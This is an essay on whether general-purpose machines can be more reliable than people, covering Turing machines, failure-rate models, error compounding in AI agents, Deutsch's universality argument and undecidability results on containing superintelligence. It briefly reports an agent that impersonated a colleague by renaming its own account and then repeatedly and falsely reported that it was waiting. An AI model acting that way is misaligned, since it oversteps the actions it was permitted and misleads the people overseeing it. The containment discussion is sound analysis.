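# Can general-purpose machines be more reliable than people at specific tasks?

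## What do general-purpose and reliable mean?

A general-purpose machine can do many different jobs without being rebuilt. The standard example is the ordinary computer, since the same laptop can keep accounts, play chess and show films. Engineers use "reliability" to mean how dependably a thing does its job, and they express it as a probability. People are general-purpose too, and the physicist David Deutsch holds that they are universal in a sense related to a computer's. People also make mistakes, and whether a general-purpose machine must make them too depends a good deal on what "general-purpose" and "reliable" mean, because each term has several meanings.

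### Turing's universal machine

The strict idea of a general-purpose machine comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary device that works along a paper tape divided into squares. At any moment the device is in one of a finite number of states and scans one square. For each pair of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In state 1 the machine writes a 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it writes a 1, moves right and returns to state 1. This machine can only print 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever.

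Turing showed that one machine can produce the sequence of any other. A table of rules is text, so one can write any machine's table as a string of letters (Turing's "standard description") and put that string on another machine's tape. He gave the complete table for one fixed machine, the universal machine, that works from such a description. In the form usual today, the tape also carries the described machine's input, whereas Turing's original machines started from a blank tape. Next to the description, the universal machine keeps a running record of the described machine's tape contents, the square it is scanning and its state. It then repeats a short cycle of steps.

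1. It finds the state and the scanned symbol in the latest entry of the record.
2. It searches the description for the rule that begins with that pair.
3. It writes a new entry with the changes that the rule calls for.
4. It goes back to step 1 and works from the new entry.

When its tape holds a description of the two-state machine, the universal machine also produces 0, 1, 0, 1, but more slowly. With a different description on the tape, it produces different output, even though its own rules haven't changed. Universality concerns only which computations a machine can carry out, not whether its programs are correct. If the tape describes a machine that adds wrongly, the universal machine will add wrongly too.

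The theory also assumes an endless tape and endless time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions might need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Turing acknowledged in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that real computers have finite memory. He also wrote that, speed aside, nobody has to design a new machine for each new process, because one digital computer can carry out all of them with a suitable program for each.

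### Hardware, programs and AI systems

People use "general-purpose" for at least three things, and arguments go wrong when they slide between them.

Universal hardware is a processor with memory that can run any program that fits in its memory. It can't do accounts or play chess until someone loads a program for the task, so the hardware alone can be reliable only at executing instructions.

Universal hardware that runs one fixed program is, in use, a single-purpose machine. The chip in a lift controller, for example, may be able to run almost any program, but the manufacturer has loaded only one, and passengers cannot change it.

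A general-purpose AI system is a trained system that takes on many kinds of task, usually stated in ordinary language. Most such systems today contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The user types a request and the model continues the text with an answer. An agent uses software tools to act over many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that assembles the text the model works from, calls the tools, tracks the state of the job and schedules checks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that assessment should always cover the whole system in operation, made up of data, software, tools and human oversight. It gives an example in which the action taken is wrong although no single component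 appears to have failed: a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician accepts it.

An AI system is general in a different sense from Turing's universal machine. Turing's construction guarantees that the universal machine follows the description on its tape exactly. A language model is a program that runs on universal hardware, stays fixed while it answers, and takes the task as input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models come with no guarantee of correctness. So a proof about universal machines does not carry over to a chatbot just because both are "general".

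### Reliability as a probability

Failure can only be judged against a specification, which states what counts as success. Wang and colleagues give a specification four parts: the outcome to reach, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and the resources it may use. They illustrate it with the log of an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. Instead it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It missed the outcome and also broke the limit on permitted actions. If the server had started, a specification that named only the outcome would have counted the run as a success despite the forbidden renaming.

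Once there is a specification, reliability has a standard meaning. The entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines it as the ability to perform as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance. A second entry expresses this ability as a probability. Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability needs documented evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid once the system or its conditions materially change.

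For a device that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, the natural measure of reliability is the failure probability per demand, which is the chance that one attempt fails. For a device that runs all the time, it is the rate of failure per hour. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets of both kinds. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* shows that the standard's per-demand figure reflects how much of the time a device is unavailable, which differs from the chance that an available device acts and gets the job wrong. With a computer program, the chance of getting the job wrong is usually the greater concern.

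The simplest model of failure over time has a constant failure rate, written λ (lambda). In every short stretch of time Δt a working device has the same chance, about λΔt, of failing, however long it has already run. To last until time t it must survive every stretch in turn, and as the stretches shrink the product of all those chances of survival becomes

R(t) = e^(-λt)

where R(t) is the probability of reaching time t without failure. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute, gives the mean time to failure as 1/λ. At λ = 0.01 per hour the mean is 100 hours, but the chance of getting through 100 hours is only about 37%. Half of such devices have failed by hour 69. NIST recommends the model for the long middle of a product's life, after the early failures and before parts wear out.

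### Random failures and systematic faults

Programs do not wear out, so engineers distinguish random failures from systematic faults. A random failure has a chance physical cause, such as a worn part or a flipped bit. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design or program that causes failure whenever the triggering input occurs. The ILO Encyclopaedia traces systematic faults to errors of specification and design that show up under a particular combination of inputs, environmental condition or data entry mistake. Replacing a worn chip fixes the problem, but a new copy of a faulty program has the same fault. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) states that only a change to the design or the process around it will help.

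IEC 61508 attributes random hardware failure to degradation of the hardware. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objected that this looks incomplete, giving the example of a bit in memory changed by stray photons. The broader definition, which includes any chance physical cause, avoids this problem.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that probability applies to software even though a program that fails on an input will fail on that input every time, because the inputs can arrive by chance. If one request in ten thousand triggers the fault, the failure probability per demand is one in ten thousand, and it changes with the mix of requests.

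Turing had made a related distinction in 1950, between "errors of functioning" and "errors of conclusion", in reply to the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes. Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave in a way its designers did not intend. Abstract machines cannot make these errors because they are mathematical fictions. Errors of conclusion arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. For example, a machine in perfect working order could type "0 = 1" repeatedly, making an error of conclusion each time.

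Errors of functioning match random failures fairly well, but errors of conclusion include more than the results of systematic faults. Turing's other example is a machine that draws general conclusions from observations. He wrote that it must sometimes be wrong, even though its method is sound. Such an error comes from misleading evidence, so there is no bug to remove. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the specification. A false weather forecast is a failure if the program has to be right about tomorrow's weather, but not necessarily if it only has to give the best forecast from today's data.

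Language models fit this scheme less neatly than a lift controller does. They usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request can succeed one time and fail the next even though nothing is broken. Turing's paper describes a computer with "a random element", an instruction to throw a die and store the result. It is probably most sensible to count the die throw as part of the input. On that view, nearly all of a model's wrong answers are errors of conclusion on working hardware, and replacing the hardware will not reduce them.

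### Errors over many steps

A small error rate per step can make failure likely over a long task. If a worker, human or machine, gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the steps are independent, and any error spoils the job, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. This is the constant failure rate again, measured per step instead of per hour. To finish the same job 99% of the time, the worker would have to average no more than about one error per 100,000 steps.

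Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how many steps a worker can complete with a given probability of success, s. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the number of steps is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

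Both assumptions are doubtful. Suppose the worker makes errors in 1% of steps on one day in ten and none on the other days. Average accuracy is still 99.9% per step, but this worker completes 1,000 steps without an error about 90% of the time. When errors cluster, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts. A worker who notices and corrects mistakes will also do better than predicted. Errors that become more frequent as the job goes on have the opposite effect, and several studies of AI systems have found that pattern.

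Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the information they needed, and most were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model tested without written-out reasoning had made an error in more than half of its runs. Later accuracy dropped further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, so the models' own errors were causing new ones. "Thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third.

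Other results are closer to the simple formula or fall below it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a constant failure rate per minute of the time a person would need, so that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, but it calls the evidence only suggestive. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model passed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, but correlation alone would have raised the figure, so later stretches of the task must have gone worse than early ones. Across all ten models in the study, average success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, a smaller drop than the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent compounding as "a useful null model". That seems about right, since the formula provides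 a baseline for comparison but forecasts the performance of any particular system poorly.

### What reliability is not

Average accuracy, the usual score on AI tests, doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable, which its users need to know. Two agents can each get 90% of a hundred tasks right on average, even if one always fails the same ten tasks and the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. The first is far easier to use, because its owner can learn to keep the ten bad tasks away from it and rely on it for the other ninety. But reliability requires more than consistency, since an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

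Safety concerns how much harm a failure does. A railway signal stuck at red is unreliable but safe as far as collisions go. Wang and colleagues make the same point about agents, which can stay safe by stopping but leave the job undone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

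Resistance to attack is another separate property. A failure probability per demand is based on some usual mix of requests, but an attacker chooses which requests to send. If one input in a billion triggers a fault, ordinary users may never send that input, while an attacker who has found it can send it every time. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements for agents, whereas Pan and colleagues want the stated operating conditions to include adversarial ones. Either approach is workable, but a figure measured without attackers does not show how well a system performs against them.

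### Two readings of the question

The question "Can a general-purpose machine be more reliable than a person?" may be about one specified task. To answer it, we fix the task, the specification and the conditions, then compare the machine's probability of failure with the person's. To be more reliable in this sense, a universal computer needs only one program that is less likely to fail than the person, and the other programs it could run don't affect the comparison.

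The question may also be about whether a single system could be more reliable than people at everything. That claim is much stronger, because one task at which people remain more reliable would refute it but would not refute the narrower claim about any other task. It is also harder to state, because people do many things for which nobody has written a specification, and without one there is no failure probability to compare.

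## Does universality make a machine as fallible as a person?

If being general-purpose forced a machine to make mistakes as often as people do, no general-purpose machine could be more reliable than a person at any task. David Deutsch's work on universality is a natural place to look for a reason why it would, because he holds that people and the most capable machines anyone could build have the same range of thought.

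### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch regards people as "universal explainers", meaning they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He compares them with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program capable of every kind of thinking people do, which for him includes science and art, falling in love, and being good or evil. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expects AGIs to be fundamentally no more intelligent than people. Deutsch gave one reason about hardware and another about software.

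On hardware, he starts from the claim that brains are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program that a universal machine can run. He acknowledges that people die, and so can have only so many conversations, and that some route-planning problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he holds that all such limits come down to speed and memory, and that people can add both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it, or its technology, to speed up their own thinking.

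According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees thinks there might still be concepts that people could never grasp, however much hardware they added. Extraterrestrials might comprehend something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that a special piece of brain for mathematical insight, or for love, could only be another computer, connected to the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals like every other piece. An artificial device that worked out the same signals could replace it in anyone born without it. He concludes that AGIs and people have "the same range".

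He also uses universality to argue that AGI is possible. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that the laws of physics allow a computer to emulate everything that physical objects do, to any level of detail. Brains are physical objects, so a computer could in principle do what they do.

Two people can have the same range in Deutsch's sense even if one does a task every day and the other always fails at it. Patel objected that between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level in an adult literacy survey, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that with so many people the cause has to be software, and that they could learn if their circumstances and wishes changed. He gave the example of an acquaintance, Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and has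 nothing in his brain preventing it, but will never want it enough to go through the learning.

### AI and artificial general intelligence

Deutsch distinguishes sharply between AGI and what he calls AI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin's summary of a talk by Deutsch, includes the claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that, as a computer program, AI is "the opposite of AGI". An AI in this sense does a job its designers had in mind, whereas an AGI creates new explanations, and Deutsch counts it as a person. Taking on many kinds of task, as a chatbot does, would not by itself make a program an AGI.

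Patel asked Deutsch how powerful a narrow AI could become if, for example, someone trained it on financial history and asked it to make a trillion dollars. Deutsch compared this with inventing the paperclip. He argued that if a "dumb arbitrage machine" finds profitable trades that nobody else has looked for, the value came from its owner's idea of how to search. Patel replied that programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, start out almost blank, so it seems fair to say that the program works out the moves. Deutsch allowed that this is possible in chess, but not in the economy, where he thought most value comes from new knowledge. He gave the example of the idea that people would want a smartphone, and said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could."

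His claim about smartphones is disputable, but a machine's reliability at a specific task doesn't depend on it. His answer about chess is more useful here, because in it he allows that a program well short of AGI could work out strong play for itself. His theory therefore doesn't rule out a narrow program that fails less often than people at a specific job.

It is hard to say what the specification for an AGI would be. Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks* says that what sets human brains apart cannot be specified in the way other attributes of programs can. Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he asks how anyone could test for disobedience, and imagines a school that teaches it as a compulsory subject and gives extra credit for not turning up. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch accordingly wants people to leave an AGI free to conjecture.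 If he is right, an AGI's reliability, like a person's, can be judged only for a named task.

### From the same range to the same reliability

Deutsch's argument about range concludes that people and AGIs can do the same things. It does not include the claim that AGIs will make as many mistakes as people, and that claim doesn't follow from it.

Two universal machines with the same table of rules can both run any program, yet differ in how often they make errors. Suppose the first gets one operation in 1,000 wrong on average, and the second gets one in 10^15 wrong. If errors are independent and a single error spoils a job of 10,000 operations, the first machine completes the job with probability 0.999^10,000, or about once in 22,000 attempts. The second fails about once in 100 billion attempts.

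The first machine still counts as universal in the sense that applies to physical machines, even though it can't be relied on to follow its own rules. Strict universality belongs to abstract machines, which never malfunction. Every physical machine makes errors at some rate. If errors disqualified a machine, no laptop or brain would be universal, and Deutsch's argument would lose its starting premise. In the interview, he says that understanding universality requires separating limits of time and memory from limits on what a machine can compute. The definition of universality also leaves out error rates.

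Universality does not determine how many mistakes a program contains, since a universal machine follows a faulty program as exactly as a correct one. If a payroll program underpays everybody born on 29 February, the computer's owner can load a better program without changing the hardware.

The argument about emulation does support the weaker conclusion that a machine can be as fallible as a person. A computer that emulated Alice's brain in fine detail would presumably reproduce her slips. But the same computer could add up a column of figures with an ordinary adding program instead. Yampolskiy (2020) notes in *Human ≠ AGI* that computers can run any algorithm that a person uses, while people cannot emulate some of the algorithms that computers run. If so, the machine can use the person's method or many others. Somebody still has to find a good program, and universality does not help with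 that.

Turing already treated accuracy as a matter of design in 1947, when he lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer then being planned. In a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he explained that a digital machine can work to any desired accuracy because its numbers can have any number of digits. Adding digits takes slightly more equipment but doesn't require more finely machined parts. Turing also wanted programs to check frequently that equations that ought to hold did hold. If a check failed, the machine would stop and display a word identifying the failed check.

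### Turing on mistakes and intelligence

A remark in the same lecture seems to support the opposite view: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." This is the start of a better argument than the one from range, because it is directly about mistakes.

Turing was answering an objection from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for that job must sometimes give no answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would search for new methods of proof and eventually find the answer. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, suggesting that it could be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, but people tend to forgive these and give them another chance. He added that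 the theorems don't determine how much intelligence a machine could show if it "makes no pretence at infallibility".

Turing returned to the point in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. The argument from the theorems assumes that the machine makes no errors, and he replied that "this is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). His example was the mathematician Gauss as a schoolboy, who found a shortcut for adding evenly spaced numbers. Suppose that, after several such sums, the teacher sets one that looks evenly spaced but isn't. Gauss might apply the shortcut and get it wrong, while slower pupils who add the numbers one at a time get it right. The sum might be 10 + 20 + 30 + 41 + 50, for instance. Gauss's shortcut, multiplying the middle number by five, gives 150, but the correct total is 151.

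The example shows that a clever method can fail where a dull one succeeds. But a computer can run the dull method, so it doesn't need Gauss's insight to meet the specification "add these numbers correctly". Gauss could also check that the numbers are evenly spaced before using the shortcut, and being more careful wouldn't make him less intelligent.

Gauss's mistake is also quite unlike a flipped bit. It comes from a guess about the pattern, and the habit of guessing is useful, while random slips have no such benefit. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* argues, in reply to Turing, that random mistakes don't free a machine from the limits on what it can compute. So even if intelligence requires some bad guesses, engineers can reduce random failures as far as they like without making the machine less intelligent.

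In 1950 Turing connected fallibility with learning. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes his remark that learnt processes do not produce complete certainty of result, since "if they did they could not be unlearnt". That seems plausible for a system that keeps learning. But Turing gave no figure, and success rates of 90% and 99.9999% both fall short of complete certainty.

### A modern version of the argument

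*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem based on a similar idea. The paper defines a consistent reasoner as a system that gives the right answer however the problem is worded. In one example, a patient named Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver the drug at different rates, and the total treatment time must be as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should use only the faster treatment, for two seconds.

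A question can give the same rate in many ways, such as 1/2 or a computer program that prints closer and closer approximations to a half. If each problem in the collection has one fixed wording, there is an AI, which the paper calls SpecialBot, that always answers correctly. But any AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. The paper concludes that human-like intelligence in AI "necessarily comes with human-like fallibility".

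A program can err "infinitely often" and still err rarely. One that errs only on the inputs 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes just 12 mistakes in the first trillion inputs. The paper does show how to use a particular AI's code to write questions it will get wrong, each about as long as the code itself. Bastounis and colleagues add that the AI will also fail on some shorter questions. But the theorem gives no failure probability for the questions that users send, so "human-like" means only that the AI, like people, is sometimes wrong.

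The theorem also states that no checking program, even one that uses randomness, can detect the AI's errors with a probability above one half on all inputs. This does not rule out statistical claims of reliability, because a failure probability per demand is an average over only the requests that arrive. That average can be tiny even if a checker does no better than chance on some unusual question that nobody asks.

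As a solution, Bastounis and colleagues propose letting the machine say "I don't know". For the dosage problems, they show that there is an AI that accepts any wording, works for a set number of minutes and then either gives a correct answer with a proof or gives up. Whether giving up counts as a failure depends on the specification. It probably would for an emergency shutdown, but a reference service could well allow it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cautions that Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that practical methods, such as declining to answer when a confidence score is low, achieve the same thing. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, find a related trade-off under strict definitions: a system that never makes a false claim, and that people assume never does, must leave unsolved some problems that a person can easily solve.

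### Too little knowledge and too little time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, gives a reason for fallibility that doesn't depend on theorems. His paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Real systems have finite hardware, and they don't control what happens around them, when new goals arrive, or how urgent those goals are. His earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field should concentrate on general-purpose systems that can work under these conditions. A system that must act before it has all the relevant facts will sometimes act wrongly, however well it reasons.

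Wang explicitly limits his premise. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he counts knowledge as sufficient when somebody can state the goal as a computation and give an algorithm that achieves it, and resources as sufficient when existing computers can run the algorithm. In that case "no 'intelligence' is needed" and computation is enough. He mentions sorting and arithmetic as jobs for conventional programs that most people would not call intelligent. So his premise gives no reason to expect mistakes on such jobs, and a machine doesn't have to be intelligent to be more reliable than a person at them. A reply to him, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger part in the definition, which would tie intelligence somewhat more closely to reliability.

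Many tasks, including much of diagnosis, have a clear test of success but no algorithm that always passes it. Suppose a certain set of symptoms comes from disease A in 90 cases out of 100 and from disease B in the other 10, and there is no time for another test. The best rule is to answer A every time, which is wrong in 10% of cases. Now suppose a doctor answers A in 80% of these cases and B in the rest, on hunches that have nothing to do with the true cause. The doctor is wrong in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26% of cases. Both the rule and the doctor make mistakes because they lack the knowledge to be certain, but the doctor makes more than twice as many. A system that could get one more test result in time might be wrong less than 10% of the time.

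The doctor could just as well make fewer errors than the rule, because the doctor might notice something about the patient that the rule leaves out. Which of the two is wrong more often depends on their evidence, methods and time, so it has to be measured.

Other tasks have no agreed test of success. If a person and a machine are each asked to write a fair obituary, one can compare how often they get names and dates wrong, but there may be no definition of fairness that everyone accepts. Wang's premise makes it likely that both will sometimes misjudge what is fair, but without an agreed test there are no failure rates to compare.

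### A person who uses the machine

Deutsch responds to the claim that machines will outstrip people by saying that people can use the same machines. He is discussing speed and memory, but his argument could be extended to reliability. If a calculator multiplies more reliably than Alice, she can use the calculator.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts that the machine is better at the job than Alice was without it. The reply also changes the comparison from a person and a machine to a person using a machine and the machine alone, which need not be equally reliable. Suppose the calculator gives a wrong result once in a billion uses, and Alice presses a wrong key once in 200 calculations. Together they fail about once in 200 calculations, nearly always because Alice pressed a wrong key. A program that passes the numbers straight to the calculator would avoid those errors. Yampolskiy expects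 the human part of any combined system to become a "useless bottleneck".

People can catch errors as well as make them. Turing remarked in 1947 that a human computer (a person employed to do calculations) can usually apply some common sense to judge how accurate an answer is, whereas the error bounds for a digital machine must rest on a proof. If someone using a calculator notices that a grocery bill of £40,000 looks odd, the person and calculator together are more reliable than the calculator and its input alone.

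Deutsch could answer that he means hardware that becomes part of the brain, rather than a separate calculator. Patel doubted that people can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Even if they can, the added hardware would be a machine, and the extended person would multiply as reliably as a machine because that hardware did the multiplying.

### Are people universal at all?

Some critics reject Deutsch's starting point. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered in evolution and only feels general because people cannot perceive their own blind spots. Its example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever but plays far below the level of a program that is not particularly hard to write. The paper also reports the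 opposing view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk that brains are general in the Turing-machine sense and can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues call even approximate Turing-completeness "far from an obvious fact", and say that even if it is true, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

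Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion from tasks that he thinks no unaided person could learn, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing. He also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a co-author of the 2026 paper. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. In the thought experiment, a device scrambles an infant's fibres into a fixed random order. No information is lost, yet LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the image.

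Deutsch could reply that a second device might unscramble the signals, and that he allows this kind of added hardware. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what counts as the person. The brain's finite memory is not a decisive objection either, because every real computer also has finite memory. A more telling difference is that an owner can replace all the software on a laptop in an afternoon, but nobody can wipe a brain and load another program.

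If the critics are right, people and AGIs don't have the same range of abilities, and the argument that they are equally reliable fails at its premise as well as its last step. Their view also suggests which tasks people are likely to do unreliably. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet on tasks that need a large working memory, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers. A cheap processor can do that multiplication exactly with a program a few lines long.

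## Do the undecidability theorems rule out a reliable general-purpose machine?

Anyone who can program can read a few lines of multiplication code and work out what they will do, but Turing and others showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Several recent papers apply such results to AI and argue that nobody can verify, contain or certify a sufficiently general system. If that meant nobody could ever show that a general-purpose machine does its job, relying on one would be hard to justify.

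### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, started on a given input, eventually stops. Suppose there is a checker, D, that takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and always answers correctly, either "stops" or "runs for ever". Using D, we can write another program, G, which takes the text of any program p and does the following.

1. It runs D to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
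2. If D answers "stops", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If D answers "runs for ever", G stops.

When G runs on its own text, it loops for ever if D's output is "stops", and it stops if D's output is "runs for ever". D is wrong either way, so no such checker exists. A more sophisticated D would fail too, because G contains a copy of whatever D we start with.

Running a program until it stops still confirms that it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never stop. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to waiting for a kettle to boil.

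### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that any property of a program's behaviour is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. Panigrahy and Sharan contrast "does the program always terminate?" with "does the program have a while loop?", which a simple text search can answer.

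The proof turns a checker for any such property into a checker for halting. One such property is "adds its two inputs correctly". For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then adds its own two inputs and prints the sum. The new program is a correct adder if M halts on w; otherwise it never reaches the addition. An algorithm that could correctly determine whether any given program is a correct adder would therefore solve the halting problem.

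*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the general form of the proof. Any program with the property can replace the adder, as long as a program that never answers lacks the property. If a program that never answers has the property, the proof uses a program without the property instead.

There is no universal test even for the specification "add these numbers correctly", yet pocket calculators add very reliably. The theorem limits a checker that must handle every possible program, but a manufacturer only needs to check the adding program in the calculator.

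### Applying the theorem to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same construction to AI safety. They suppose that an algorithm could decide, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. They then define a program, HaltHarm, that first runs a machine T on an input I and then carries out a harmful operation. Running T harms nobody, because T has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so the supposed algorithm would solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would have at least one harmful operation available, and conclude that total containment is "in principle, impossible".

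Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks everything would prevent harm, but it fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. They do consider complete isolation, for instance in a Faraday cage, but object that people would lose the machine's benefits. Their theorem rules out a method that perfectly separates harmful programs from harmless ones, but not one that stops every harmful program and some harmless ones too.

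Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. Engineers already accept such a rate for every safety device they build, since even a failure probability of one in a billion is positive. Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none of them will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence extends to superintelligence, partly because of how machine-learning systems adapt. That worry is sensible, but it doesn't come from the theorem.

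### One algorithm for every program, or a proof for one program

No algorithm is right about every program, but that doesn't mean nobody can prove anything about any program. Alfonseca and colleagues make this distinction clear when they define the halting problem, but their title blurs it.

Some programs can be proved correct without a general-purpose checker. One example is a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Its counter starts at 1 and goes up by one on each pass through a loop. Nothing else in the loop changes the counter, so the program reaches the pass for 1,000, which is the 1,000th pass, and then stops. After k passes the total is k(k+1)/2. This is true after one pass, and if it is true after k passes, adding k+1 makes it true after k+1 passes. So the final total is 500,500.

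Pérez-Acle gives an example of about the same length that nobody can settle. His program tests whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 5 + 3. If it finds an exception, it "opens the safe", his stand-in for any forbidden action. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. As The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* explains, a finite search could disprove the conjecture, but checking case by case can never prove it.

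The Goldbach program is hard to judge because its safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, and not because it is long or runs on a universal machine. An engineer who wanted a dependable safe would not write the program that way. If somebody proves the conjecture, the program can be certified as safe.

In November 2026 that happened to a more famous problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. One can write a program that stops only if the hypothesis is false, and for a long time nobody could say whether it would run for ever. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies each logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge works at the AI company Anthropic and found the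 proof with the help of its model Claude, and the proof is too long for any person to check.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in the proof. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

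Language models make mistakes, but a mistaken step would have to get past the checker. Lean has had bugs too, as Hindustan Times notes, but the part that checks proofs is small, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in versions written separately. Checking the statement matters as much as checking the proof, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would have been useless.

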